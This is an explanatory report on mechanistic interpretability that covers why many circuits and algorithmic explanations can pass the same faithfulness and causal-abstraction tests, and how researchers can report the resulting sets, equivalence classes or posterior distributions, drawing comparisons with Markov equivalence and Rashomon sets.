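# Sets, equivalence classes and probability distributions of mechanistic explanations for a neural network

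## What does it mean for one network to have several valid mechanistic explanations?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights that determine what the network does, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. Researchers try to recover it by working out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour and what those parts compute, and they test their answers with experiments on the running network.

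Research on mechanistic explanations usually produces one explanation, often with a definite name such as "the induction circuit". Several groups have found that many different explanations of the same behaviour in the same network can pass the same checks. Some researchers therefore report all the explanations that pass, what these have in common, or a probability distribution over them, and no longer present one explanation as the mechanism. To understand such a report, readers need to know what an explanation consists of and what it must do to pass.

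### Circuits, ablation and patching

A network's computation graph has a node for each component and an edge wherever one component uses another's output. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Every component reads from the residual stream, a shared running total, and adds its output to it. Almost any component can therefore use the output of any earlier one, so the graph has many edges.

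A circuit is a subgraph that someone proposes as responsible for a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives induction as an example. Given the sequence A B C A B, a network that has picked up the pattern should predict C. In a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, the circuit consists of two heads and the connection between them. The head in the first layer copies information about each symbol into the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the first B. At the second B, the head in the second layer uses that information to attend to the position of C, and predicts C.

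To test whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation switches the component off, by setting its output to zero or to an average. Activation patching replaces its activation (the numbers it outputs) with the one it has on another input. For a set of components $S$ and an input $x$, the effect is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde{h}$ stands for the replacement values and $M$ is a score, for instance the margin by which the network prefers the right answer. Everything downstream of $S$ runs as usual on the altered values. Patching takes three runs, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*: one on a clean input, one on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information, and one in which the experimenter copies activations across. Copying corrupted activations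 into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

Whether a neuron is judged to be part of a circuit can depend on which values replace its activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 MLP neurons with large effects. Setting these neurons to zero (zero ablation) cut the margin for the right answer by 27%, but giving them the values they take on other capital questions (patching) left it almost unchanged. Their activations hardly vary across questions, so zeroing them removes a nearly constant signal on which the answer depends, and Yavuz found no evidence that it removes information about a particular city. A researcher who relied on zero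 ablation would therefore include the neurons in a circuit for recalling capitals, while one who relied on patching would leave them out.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated or patched. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour, so researchers have to decide how much is enough. They also have to decide what counts as outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections that the search rejected. In Makou and colleagues' experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. A circuit's validity therefore always depends on the choice of graph, replacement values, score and tolerance.

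### Starting from the circuit or starting from the algorithm

A mechanistic explanation identifies both the circuit where a computation happens and what that computation is. For induction, the computation is the rule "find the last time this symbol appeared and copy what came next". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) sorts the field's methods by which of the two they identify first.

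Researchers more often work in the order "where, then what", first finding a faithful circuit and then working out what its parts do. Several methods automate the first step. ACDC works backwards through the graph from the output, patching one edge at a time and discarding each edge whose effect falls below a threshold. Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients, which is much faster but less exact. Other methods use optimisation to learn which edges they can remove. Each method usually returns a single subgraph, without indicating how many others would have worked as well.

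In the opposite order, "what, then where", the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm with named intermediate variables, then looks for places in the network that behave like those variables. Several algorithms can compute the same function. For example, XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One program can compute it by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. The two programs always give the same output but use different intermediate variables, so only an experiment on the network's internals could favour one over the other.

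Causal abstraction is the standard for such an experiment. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match corresponding interventions on the network. The usual intervention is an interchange. The researcher runs the network on a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, takes the internal value that the source produced, puts it in place of the base's value and lets the base run finish. The same swap in the algorithm gives a predicted output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

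$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2} \sum_{b,\,s \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[A(b,s) = N(b,s)\big],$$

with $X$ the set of inputs, and $A(b,s)$ and $N(b,s)$ the outputs of the algorithm and the network after the swap. With a large set of inputs, researchers sample pairs instead of trying them all. An IIA of 100% over every pair means that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment.

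A worked example in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows why this is a stricter demand than getting the right answers. The network computes AND on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with true as 1 and false as 0. Its hidden units are h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and it outputs true when h₁ + h₂ > 1. This gives the right answer for all four input pairs. The candidate algorithm copies each input into a separate variable and takes the AND of the two variables. Suppose the base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, false), and the first hidden unit and the algorithm's first variable both take their values from the source. The algorithm's variables are then both true, so it outputs true. The network outputs false, because h₁ is 0.45 from the source and h₂ is 0.5 from the base, which add up to only 0.95. Six of the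 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%.

### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues checked whether only one explanation would pass tests this demanding. They trained networks so small that they could enumerate the candidate explanations instead of relying on a search method to find the right one.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. With two inputs and one output, it has 18 connections, which have 262,144 subsets. The experimenters ran each candidate circuit by itself, with the rest of the network deleted, and measured its error as the share of inputs on which its output differed from the full network's. They found 85 circuits with no error.

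The next step was to interpret each circuit. The activations are continuous numbers and the function is logical, so an interpretation has to specify which activations of each unit count as true, and there is often more than one way to do this. Suppose a hidden unit has activation 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when exactly one is true and 0.9 when both are. If activations above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.4 count as true, the unit computes OR. If the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.9, it computes AND. Counting activations below the threshold as true instead gives the negation of OR or AND. Many such choices fail because the interpretations of the units must be consistent across the whole circuit, but an average of about 536 consistent interpretations remained for each of the 85 circuits. That makes roughly 45,500 complete explanations of a network that computes a very simple function.

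Starting from the algorithm did not produce a unique explanation. With only two candidate algorithms for XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 159 mappings onto the network that were minimal and had perfect IIA. A second network trained on XOR had 59 perfect circuits. For that network, they tested 56 formulas for the function, and four fitted. The test was informative, since it ruled out 52 formulas that give the right outputs, but it did not narrow the candidates to one.

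Larger networks had far more explanations. Across the range of sizes in the study, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for explanations that start from a circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 for mappings that start from an algorithm. The number of explanations fell when a network had to learn more functions at once, up to four, plausibly because it had less spare capacity for alternatives. Language models are very large and also learn a very large number of tasks, so the two trends oppose each other, and there is no measurement of which is stronger. The largest case in the study is one part of a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where the search found 3,209 passing circuits.

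Whether these explanations conflict depends on what each one claims. If the claim about each circuit is only that it suffices for XOR, all 85 claims can be true together, and the network may simply contain redundant ways to compute the same answer. The claims conflict when a researcher calls one circuit the mechanism, because that implies the other 84 are not. Interpretations conflict more directly, because labeling a hidden unit OR attributes a different function to it than labeling it AND, and the two labels lead to different predictions about the effect of forcing the unit to an intermediate value.

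The figure of 85 circuits depends on how the circuits were tested and counted, but the finding that more than one circuit passes does not, at least for networks like these. Each circuit was run alone, with everything else deleted, which never happens inside the working network. A researcher who instead patched the surroundings with ordinary activations might pass a different list. The enumeration also counts larger circuits separately from the smaller ones they contain. If five connections suffice and adding a sixth doesn't change the output, both circuits are counted, although they arguably represent only one idea. The search also undercounts, because its sparsity cut-off excluded some circuits that would have passed.

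### Evidence from language models

The networks in that study are toys. Enumerating every circuit of a language model is infeasible, but partial enumerations are possible. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step riddles, such as one whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched them with their activations from the simpler question about the main character. In most cases this shifted the model's preference from the final answer to the intermediate one, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

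Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons and found that changing a model's preferred answer to a riddle rarely required all twelve. Among the riddles where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. These pairs occurred mostly where the model's initial confidence in its answer was low, but Yavuz noticed this pattern only after seeing the results and labels it exploratory. Being able to change an answer is a weaker property than being a faithful circuit. Makou and colleagues did study circuits, and found structurally different but interchangeable subgraphs in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

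*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It studied indirect-object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The study used five models that differed only in their random seed and shared the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. It swapped the activations of sets of heads between prompts and recorded how often the answer followed the swap. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads carried the answer reliably enough to pass the test, and no single head did. GPT-2 small itself needed three heads.

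So a smallest explanation can be unique, even in a real language model, when the units are whole attention heads and the question is which heads carry the answer. This is a much narrower result than finding a unique mechanism. Identifying two heads doesn't explain how they find the name or where their input comes from, and a larger set that also passes the test remains a rival explanation unless we reject it for its size alone.

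### Adding criteria, doubting the tests or reporting the multiplicity

When several explanations all pass, a researcher can keep adding criteria until only one is left. The obvious first criterion is to prefer the smallest circuit, and He and colleagues' pairs show that this sometimes works. The researcher could also test a wider range of inputs, or intervene inside the circuit as well as around it. Some added criteria are improvements because they expose explanations that would have failed under conditions someone cares about, while others only break ties. Training isn't guaranteed to leave a network using the smallest circuit that would do the job, so the smallest circuit may be no truer an explanation than the ones rejected.

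A researcher can also conclude that the tests are at fault. The strongest case for this is in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which concerns causal abstraction. An algorithm's variable may be spread over a whole layer, so researchers apply an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the layer's activations in new coordinates. They make the swap in those coordinates and map the result back. Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction on the map, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that computes the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then retain everything about the input, so a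 flexible enough map can construct the variable from them even if the network never computed it.

The experiments support this. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100% on indirect-object identification. A perfect score under such a map is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm, and some of the multiple explanations reported in the literature may come from tests that are too easy to pass. But permissive maps cannot explain all of them, because the 85 circuits in the XOR network were found without an alignment map, by deleting connections and comparing outputs. Restricting the map would make the test stricter, but it requires an assumption about how networks encode information, and researchers disagree about that.

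Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is sufficient if it lets its user predict or manipulate the network, however many alternatives it has. That is reasonable as long as the alternatives lead to the same predictions and manipulations. Where they differ, a user who knows only one of them has no way to notice the difference. This is the main reason to take the remaining approach, which is to keep the explanations that pass and report that there are several. The rest of this report covers that approach.

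## What should be reported when the tests do not single out one explanation?

A list of passing explanations is useful only to readers who know the test, the candidates considered and the error allowed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard way of stating all three. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, without a correction for the number of tests, found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Interpretability methods can likewise return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper attributes some of these failures to careless statistics, but argues that, more fundamentally, the experiments often do not determine a single explanation.

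### A task made of queries, candidates and an error measure

In this framework an explanation is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, known as causal queries. One query might ask what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, and another what it would output if an experimenter forced a particular activation to a particular value. An interpretability task consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over queries, which sets how much each question matters, a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as all subgraphs of the computation graph, and an error measure $D$, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's. The risk of an explanation $e$ is its average error over the queries:

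$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[ D\big(q(f),\, S_e(q)\big) \big],$$

where $q(f)$ is the true answer for the network $f$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation gives. The task is identifiable if exactly one member of $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest risk, apart from symmetries that the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as a rotation of the coordinates that describe a layer.

Familiar tests fit this scheme. In a test of circuit faithfulness, the candidates are subgraphs, the query ablates everything outside the candidate, and the error measures the difference between two output distributions. In an interchange intervention test, the candidates are alignments between an algorithm and the network, and the error is 0 if the outputs match and 1 if they don't. When $\mu$ gives every swap the same weight, interchange intervention accuracy is exactly $1 - L_\mu$.

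If several explanations share the lowest risk, the paper recommends reporting the whole equivalence class (in practice, a confidence set) instead of one arbitrary member. It also recommends reporting the lowest risk itself. If even the lowest risk is high, the class of candidates is probably too narrow, and researchers can learn little about the network from a tie among the best ones.

Researchers choose the three parts of the task to suit their purposes, so there is no single correct explanation of a network. Once they have chosen, though, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the lowest risk. Someone could still choose the parts to favour a particular explanation, for instance by comparing it with only a few weak alternatives. The framework does not prevent this, but the shortlist of candidate explanations appears in the report, where readers can recognise it as an assumption.

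### A network with two sufficient pathways

The paper's worked example is a network with one input $X$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output $Y$ is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so $Y$ always equals $X$, and either node alone would be enough to produce this output. The four candidate circuits contain neither node, only $A$, only $B$, or both. A circuit makes its predictions with the excluded nodes set to 0 and ignores any change a query makes to those nodes.

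Suppose the only query is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs. Then $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all have zero risk, while the empty circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong with probability $p$. Preferring smaller circuits rules out $\{A,B\}$ but leaves $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ tied. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that doesn't depend on the nodes' labels must rank these two circuits equally, and only an arbitrary rule such as alphabetical order would separate them.

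We now add four queries about the output when an experimenter forces $A$ to 0, $A$ to 1, $B$ to 0 or $B$ to 1. Forcing $A$ to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input. The change does not affect the circuit $\{B\}$, which still predicts $Y = X$ and is therefore wrong whenever $X$ is 0. With $p = 1/2$ and equal weight on all five queries, the errors are as follows.

| Circuit | Ordinary output | $A$ forced to 0 | $A$ forced to 1 | $B$ forced to 0 | $B$ forced to 1 | Risk |
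|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither node | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $\{A,B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task is now identifiable, and the only explanation left is the one that the preference for small circuits would have discarded.

The example is a realizable case, meaning that at least one candidate answers every query without error. In such cases, adding queries can remove candidates from the set of exact explanations but cannot add any, because an explanation that is right about every query in a list is also right about every query in a shorter list taken from it. A researcher therefore cannot make an explanation unique by using fewer queries. Here the set falls from three circuits to two when the query that forces $A$ to 1 eliminates $\{B\}$, and to one when the query that forces $B$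 to 1 eliminates $\{A\}$.

This guarantee fails outside the realizable case. Suppose two circuits have errors of 0.1 and 0.2 on one query, so the first is the unique best explanation. If a second query with equal weight reverses the errors, both circuits average 0.15 and the set of best explanations grows from one to two. Averaging causes a related problem when researchers accept every explanation whose risk is at or below some limit. A circuit with an error of 0.2 on one query fails a limit of 0.1, but adding an equally weighted query on which it has no error halves its risk to 0.1, so it passes. Researchers can avoid this by applying the limit to each query separately.

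### Exact sets, tolerances, confidence sets and posteriors

A report of all the explanations that pass can take four forms, which make different claims.

The exact passing set contains every explanation that answers all the declared queries without error. The 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network are an example. This set is a true equivalence class, because grouping candidates that give the same answers to every query divides them into separate groups, and the exact passing set is the group whose answers match the network's.

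Small circuits in language models almost never reproduce the full model exactly, so researchers usually report the set of explanations whose risk is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. The choice of $\varepsilon$ can bring back explanations that the queries had ruled out. In the two-pathway network, a tolerance of 0.2 readmits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ even with all five queries. Such a set is also not strictly an equivalence class, because closeness is not transitive. Suppose a network answers 100 yes-or-no prompts, one circuit differs from it on five of them, and another circuit differs from it on five others. Both circuits are within 5% of the network, but they disagree with each other on ten prompts. A claim that is nearly true of one member may therefore be much less true of another. A researcher who collected everything within 5% of the first circuit, instead of within 5% of the network,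 would also leave out the second circuit.

To build either kind of set, the researcher needs to know each explanation's risk, but in practice can only estimate it from a sample of prompts and interventions. A confidence set allows for the sampling error: a 95% confidence set comes from a procedure that would include the target in 95% of repeated experiments. When several explanations are tied for best, the researcher has to say whether the target is one of them or all of them, because a procedure that includes each one in 95% of experiments will often include all of them together in fewer than 95%.

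A posterior distribution also gives each explanation a probability. To calculate it, the researcher needs a prior (how probable each explanation was before the experiment) and a likelihood (how probable the data would be under each explanation). When the data cannot distinguish between a group of explanations, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the prior. A researcher who initially believes that $\{A\}$ is twice as probable as $\{B\}$, and who observes only ordinary outputs, will still believe this after a million runs.

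### Spread that more data will not remove

A confidence set can be large, or a posterior diffuse, either because the researcher has not collected enough data or because the task is not identifiable. In the second case, more data of the same kind will not help.

The two-pathway network shows the difference. Suppose an experimenter picks one of the five queries and one input at random for each run, and drops any circuit whose prediction fails. The circuit $\{A\}$ has a risk of 0.2, so it survives $n$ runs with probability $0.8^n$, which is about 11% after 10 runs and 1% after 20. If the experimenter observes only ordinary outputs, $\{A\}$ survives every run. A researcher with a real network can likewise collect more data and check whether the set keeps shrinking. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) draws a related distinction for predictive models, between true and empirical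 Rashomon sets. The true set depends on a model's error over the whole population, and the empirical set on its error in a particular dataset. More data brings the empirical set closer to the true one, but the true one may still have many members.

He et al. give a lower bound on the number of trials needed to establish a claim about a mechanism. The bound depends on an information distance $D^*$, which is the average evidence that one trial of the best permitted experiment provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If $D^*$ is zero, a procedure that limits false claims to a rate $\alpha$ will assert the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however many trials it uses. If $D^*$ is positive, a procedure with the same limit that is certain to assert the claim eventually needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. For the claim that some small set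 of components passes a threshold, $D^*$ shrinks with the square of the gap between the best set's score and the threshold, so halving the gap makes the required number of trials about four times as large.

They also give a pair of networks for which $D^*$ is zero. In one, four units feed back into each other, and in the other the signal passes along a chain without feedback. At a certain delay after the input, the two have identical input-output behaviour, so setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four.

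When a task is not identifiable, the remedy depends on the reason. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes underspecification, in which the class of candidate explanations is so flexible that many of them fit, from overdetermination, in which the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient. The remedy for underspecification is a narrower class of candidates, while overdetermination requires more discriminating queries, usually interventions on particular components. It was obvious which interventions to add in the two-pathway network, but nobody knows in advance which ones will work in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only on some inputs.

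### Markov equivalence in causal discovery

Researchers who infer causes from data have reported classes of explanations for decades. They draw causal hypotheses as directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Different graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same statistical independences. No amount of observational data alone can distinguish between them.

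*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) illustrates this with three variables. The chain $X \to Z \to Y$, the reversed chain $X \leftarrow Z \leftarrow Y$ and the fork $X \leftarrow Z \to Y$ all imply that $X$ and $Y$ are independent once $Z$ is known, and they imply no other independence. Suppose hot weather ($Z$) increases both ice-cream sales ($X$) and swimming accidents ($Y$). The fork is the right graph, but the data fit the first chain equally well, in which ice-cream sales cause hot weather and hot weather causes accidents. In the graph $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, however, $X$ and $Y$ are independent but generally become dependent once $Z$ is known, so data can distinguish it from the other three.

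*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) shows that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. A graph's skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads removed. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to one variable from two variables with no direct link between them, as in $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$.

This criterion makes a compact report possible. The researcher draws the shared skeleton, puts an arrowhead on every link whose direction is the same throughout the class, and leaves the other links plain. The result is called a completed partially directed acyclic graph. For the chains and the fork, it is $X - Z - Y$. In a four-variable graph such as $W - X \to Z \leftarrow Y$, the directions of the two links into $Z$ are settled, and the direction between $W$ and $X$ is open. If ten variables all have direct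 links to each other, one drawing without arrowheads stands for 3,628,800 equivalent graphs, one for each possible ordering of the variables. Readers have to know the rules for filling in the arrowheads, since some choices are not allowed. For example, $X - Z - Y$ excludes $X \to Z \leftarrow Y$ because that graph has a v-structure that the class lacks.

Interventions split these classes further. If an experimenter sets $Z$ directly, only $Y$ responds in the first chain, only $X$ in the reversed chain, and both in the fork, so one experiment separates all three. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extends the graphical criterion to interventions. It adds a node for each intervention, with arrows to the variables that the intervention changes, and then compares skeletons and v-structures as before.

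Interpretability researchers, by contrast, already know the direction of every connection in a network and want to know which connections matter and what they compute. They can also easily intervene on any part of the network. But they have no equivalent of Verma and Pearl's theorem, a simple structural test for whether two circuits in a general network belong to the same class.

### Rashomon sets of predictive models

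A second precedent comes from statistics. Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that models with nearly the same accuracy may base their predictions on different features, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) turns the observation into a definition. Given a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$, the Rashomon set is

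$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \varepsilon \big\},$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and the average is over the data $Z$. The reference might be a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict how severe an injury is. The set then contains every model in the class that predicts about as well as the flowchart or better.

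The analyst uses the set to see how much a conclusion depends on the choice of model. Suppose two columns in a dataset carry the same information. One good model relies entirely on the first column and another entirely on the second, so each column's importance ranges from zero to total across the set. An analyst who fitted only one of these models would have reported one column as essential. The same situation arises inside a single network with the two pathways $A$ and $B$.

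Nobody has a principled way to choose $\varepsilon$. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes that practitioners may set it as a fixed amount or a percentage of the best model's error, and recommends making it as large as the application permits, because a larger set offers more models to choose from. That advice suits someone who needs a good model to use, but not someone who wants to know how an existing network works, because a larger tolerance then only adds candidate explanations and makes the answer vaguer.

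### Stating the quantity, the interventions and the class

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an interpretability claim should name its estimand (the exact quantity it is about), the class of interventions it covers and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. *Dead Salmons* makes a similar recommendation.

Their running example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from one layer's activations, the evidence supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. This result does not show that the layer is the only refusal mechanism, because other pathways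 might be equally sufficient, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of attack. A third and harder question is whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it had complied with.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often published claims go beyond their evidence. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method had established. This was a pilot study, and its result depended on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal. Some of the papers may have used those verbs loosely, so the result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false conclusions.

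Joshi and colleagues also define identifiability for quantities as well as for whole explanations. A quantity is identifiable up to a class if it has the same value for every member, so researchers can report that value without knowing which member is right. In the two-pathway network, all three circuits that pass the first test give the same ordinary output, so that output is identifiable, but they imply different effects of forcing $A$ to 1. How far a user needs to narrow the class therefore depends on the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier built on a model's activations can work even when it is very unclear how the activations represent a concept. Steering the model requires knowing which group of dimensions carries the concept, and editing a single fact requires isolating the individual element.

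### Letting simplicity choose

One objection is that scientists always face several hypotheses that fit the data, and they choose the simplest. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reports a result that seems to support doing the same here. Under weak assumptions, a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. If every complicated function has a simple one within a certain distance, then a set large enough to include everything within that distance of some complicated function also includes a simple one.

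The result concerns a choice of which model to use, though. Once someone deploys the simple model, it produces the predictions, whereas picking the simplest circuit as an explanation doesn't change how the network computes. The network may not have learned the simplest mechanism, and in the two-pathway network both of the smallest circuits incorrectly predict the effects of interventions.

Choosing the simplest explanation can also leave ties. The tie is exact in the two-pathway network, and Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible circuits remained after selecting for faithfulness and small size. *Dead Salmons* accepts a preference for simple explanations as long as researchers declare it, either by restricting the class of candidates or by giving simpler ones a higher prior probability. Researchers then report the explanations that remain under that preference.

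### Whether the network runs one true algorithm

A realist would object that the network does something definite, so there is one right answer and a set of explanations only reflects our ignorance of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a view of this kind, holding that a network which generalises to new data contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. The idealised version, the "ur-explanation", describes the behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned, and they argue that it is unique. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. On their view, a circuit that only reproduces the network's outputs is behaviourally faithful, but an explanatorily faithful account must also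 match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer.

*Dead Salmons* replies that reporting a set is compatible with realism. A realist who wants to recover the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, and identifiability is the question of whether the evidence does so. The two-pathway network shows how both sides can be right. Both nodes do in fact copy the input, and the output combines them, but a researcher who observes only ordinary outputs cannot find this out. Requiring explanations to match intermediate activations means making more queries, which may well shrink the set. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is a reason to keep looking for such queries, but not to present one explanation as the true one before the queries have ruled out the others.

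A realist might add that the many circuits are one mechanism seen in different ways. Makou and colleagues support this by showing that the circuits the discovery method returns for different inputs on the same task are interchangeable. They call this phantom specialization, because the model only appears to have a special circuit for each kind of input.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis instead and obtained a very different result. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings, including the type of ablation, the score and the size threshold, and converted each circuit into the kind of statement that a company might file with a regulator. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 48% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late layers. Two combinations chosen at random gave different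 statements 73% of the time, or 59% of the time if they used the same score. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, and the circuits' functional agreement was close to chance. However, among circuits of equal size, the statements were more stable than for random circuits, so the discovered circuits were not arbitrary. The study covers one model and one task.

These findings are compatible because an equivalence class is defined only relative to a stated test. Mahale's circuits passed different tests, so they do not form one class and need not be interchangeable. The study shows how much information a report omits if it gives a circuit, or even a set of circuits, without the settings that produced it.

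Another way to get a single explanation is to train the network to have one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of labelled concepts just before the output. By design, the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts plus a remainder, so users can read the contributions directly instead of inferring them. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The exactness is guaranteed only for that final sum, not for any account of how the earlier layers compute the concepts, and the approach doesn't help researchers who study existing models.

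### Understanding a set of explanations

People want explanations to help them understand something, and a list of thousands of circuits seems unlikely to do that. *Dead Salmons* acknowledges that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. This objection would be decisive if the method produced a raw list.

A class with many members can still have a short description, as the partly directed graphs in causal discovery show. The description doesn't have to be a list of shared parts. In the two-pathway network, no node appears in all three circuits that reproduce the ordinary output, but they can be described together as the circuits that contain $A$ or $B$. This description also shows that the network has a backup, which no single circuit shows.

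Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, go further and suggest that what stays constant across implementations may itself be the explanation. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm remained fairly consistent through training and across model sizes, while the components that implemented it changed. They also cite work that repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features. The individual features varied between training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. In cases like these, a single detailed explanation would have presented accidental details as part of the mechanism.

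This reply is limited because the set of explanations that pass the tests may not have a short description. If the explanations have nothing in common at any level people can grasp, the set may accurately reflect the evidence without helping anyone understand the network. A single explanation chosen for readability would be easier to follow, but readers would have no reason to believe it over the others.

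### Sets built on a flawed test

Even a complete and well-described set of explanations is only as good as the test that defines it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that the standard test can give a higher score to the worse of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output distribution matched the full model's on one set of prompts. They then ran the circuit on separate prompts, replacing the activations on excluded connections with activations from other prompts, and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For one task, they instead measured how often the circuit completed the sentence correctly. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the separate prompts.

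They ran four discovery methods, including ACDC and edge attribution patching, on four tasks in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs were misranked when the faithfulness test also used activations from other prompts. The preferred circuit was usually worse by an average of only one or two percentage points. Other replacement values led to much larger errors. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly edited a published circuit for completing a date range with a later year. Replacing activations with zeros raised the misranking rate among the edited circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

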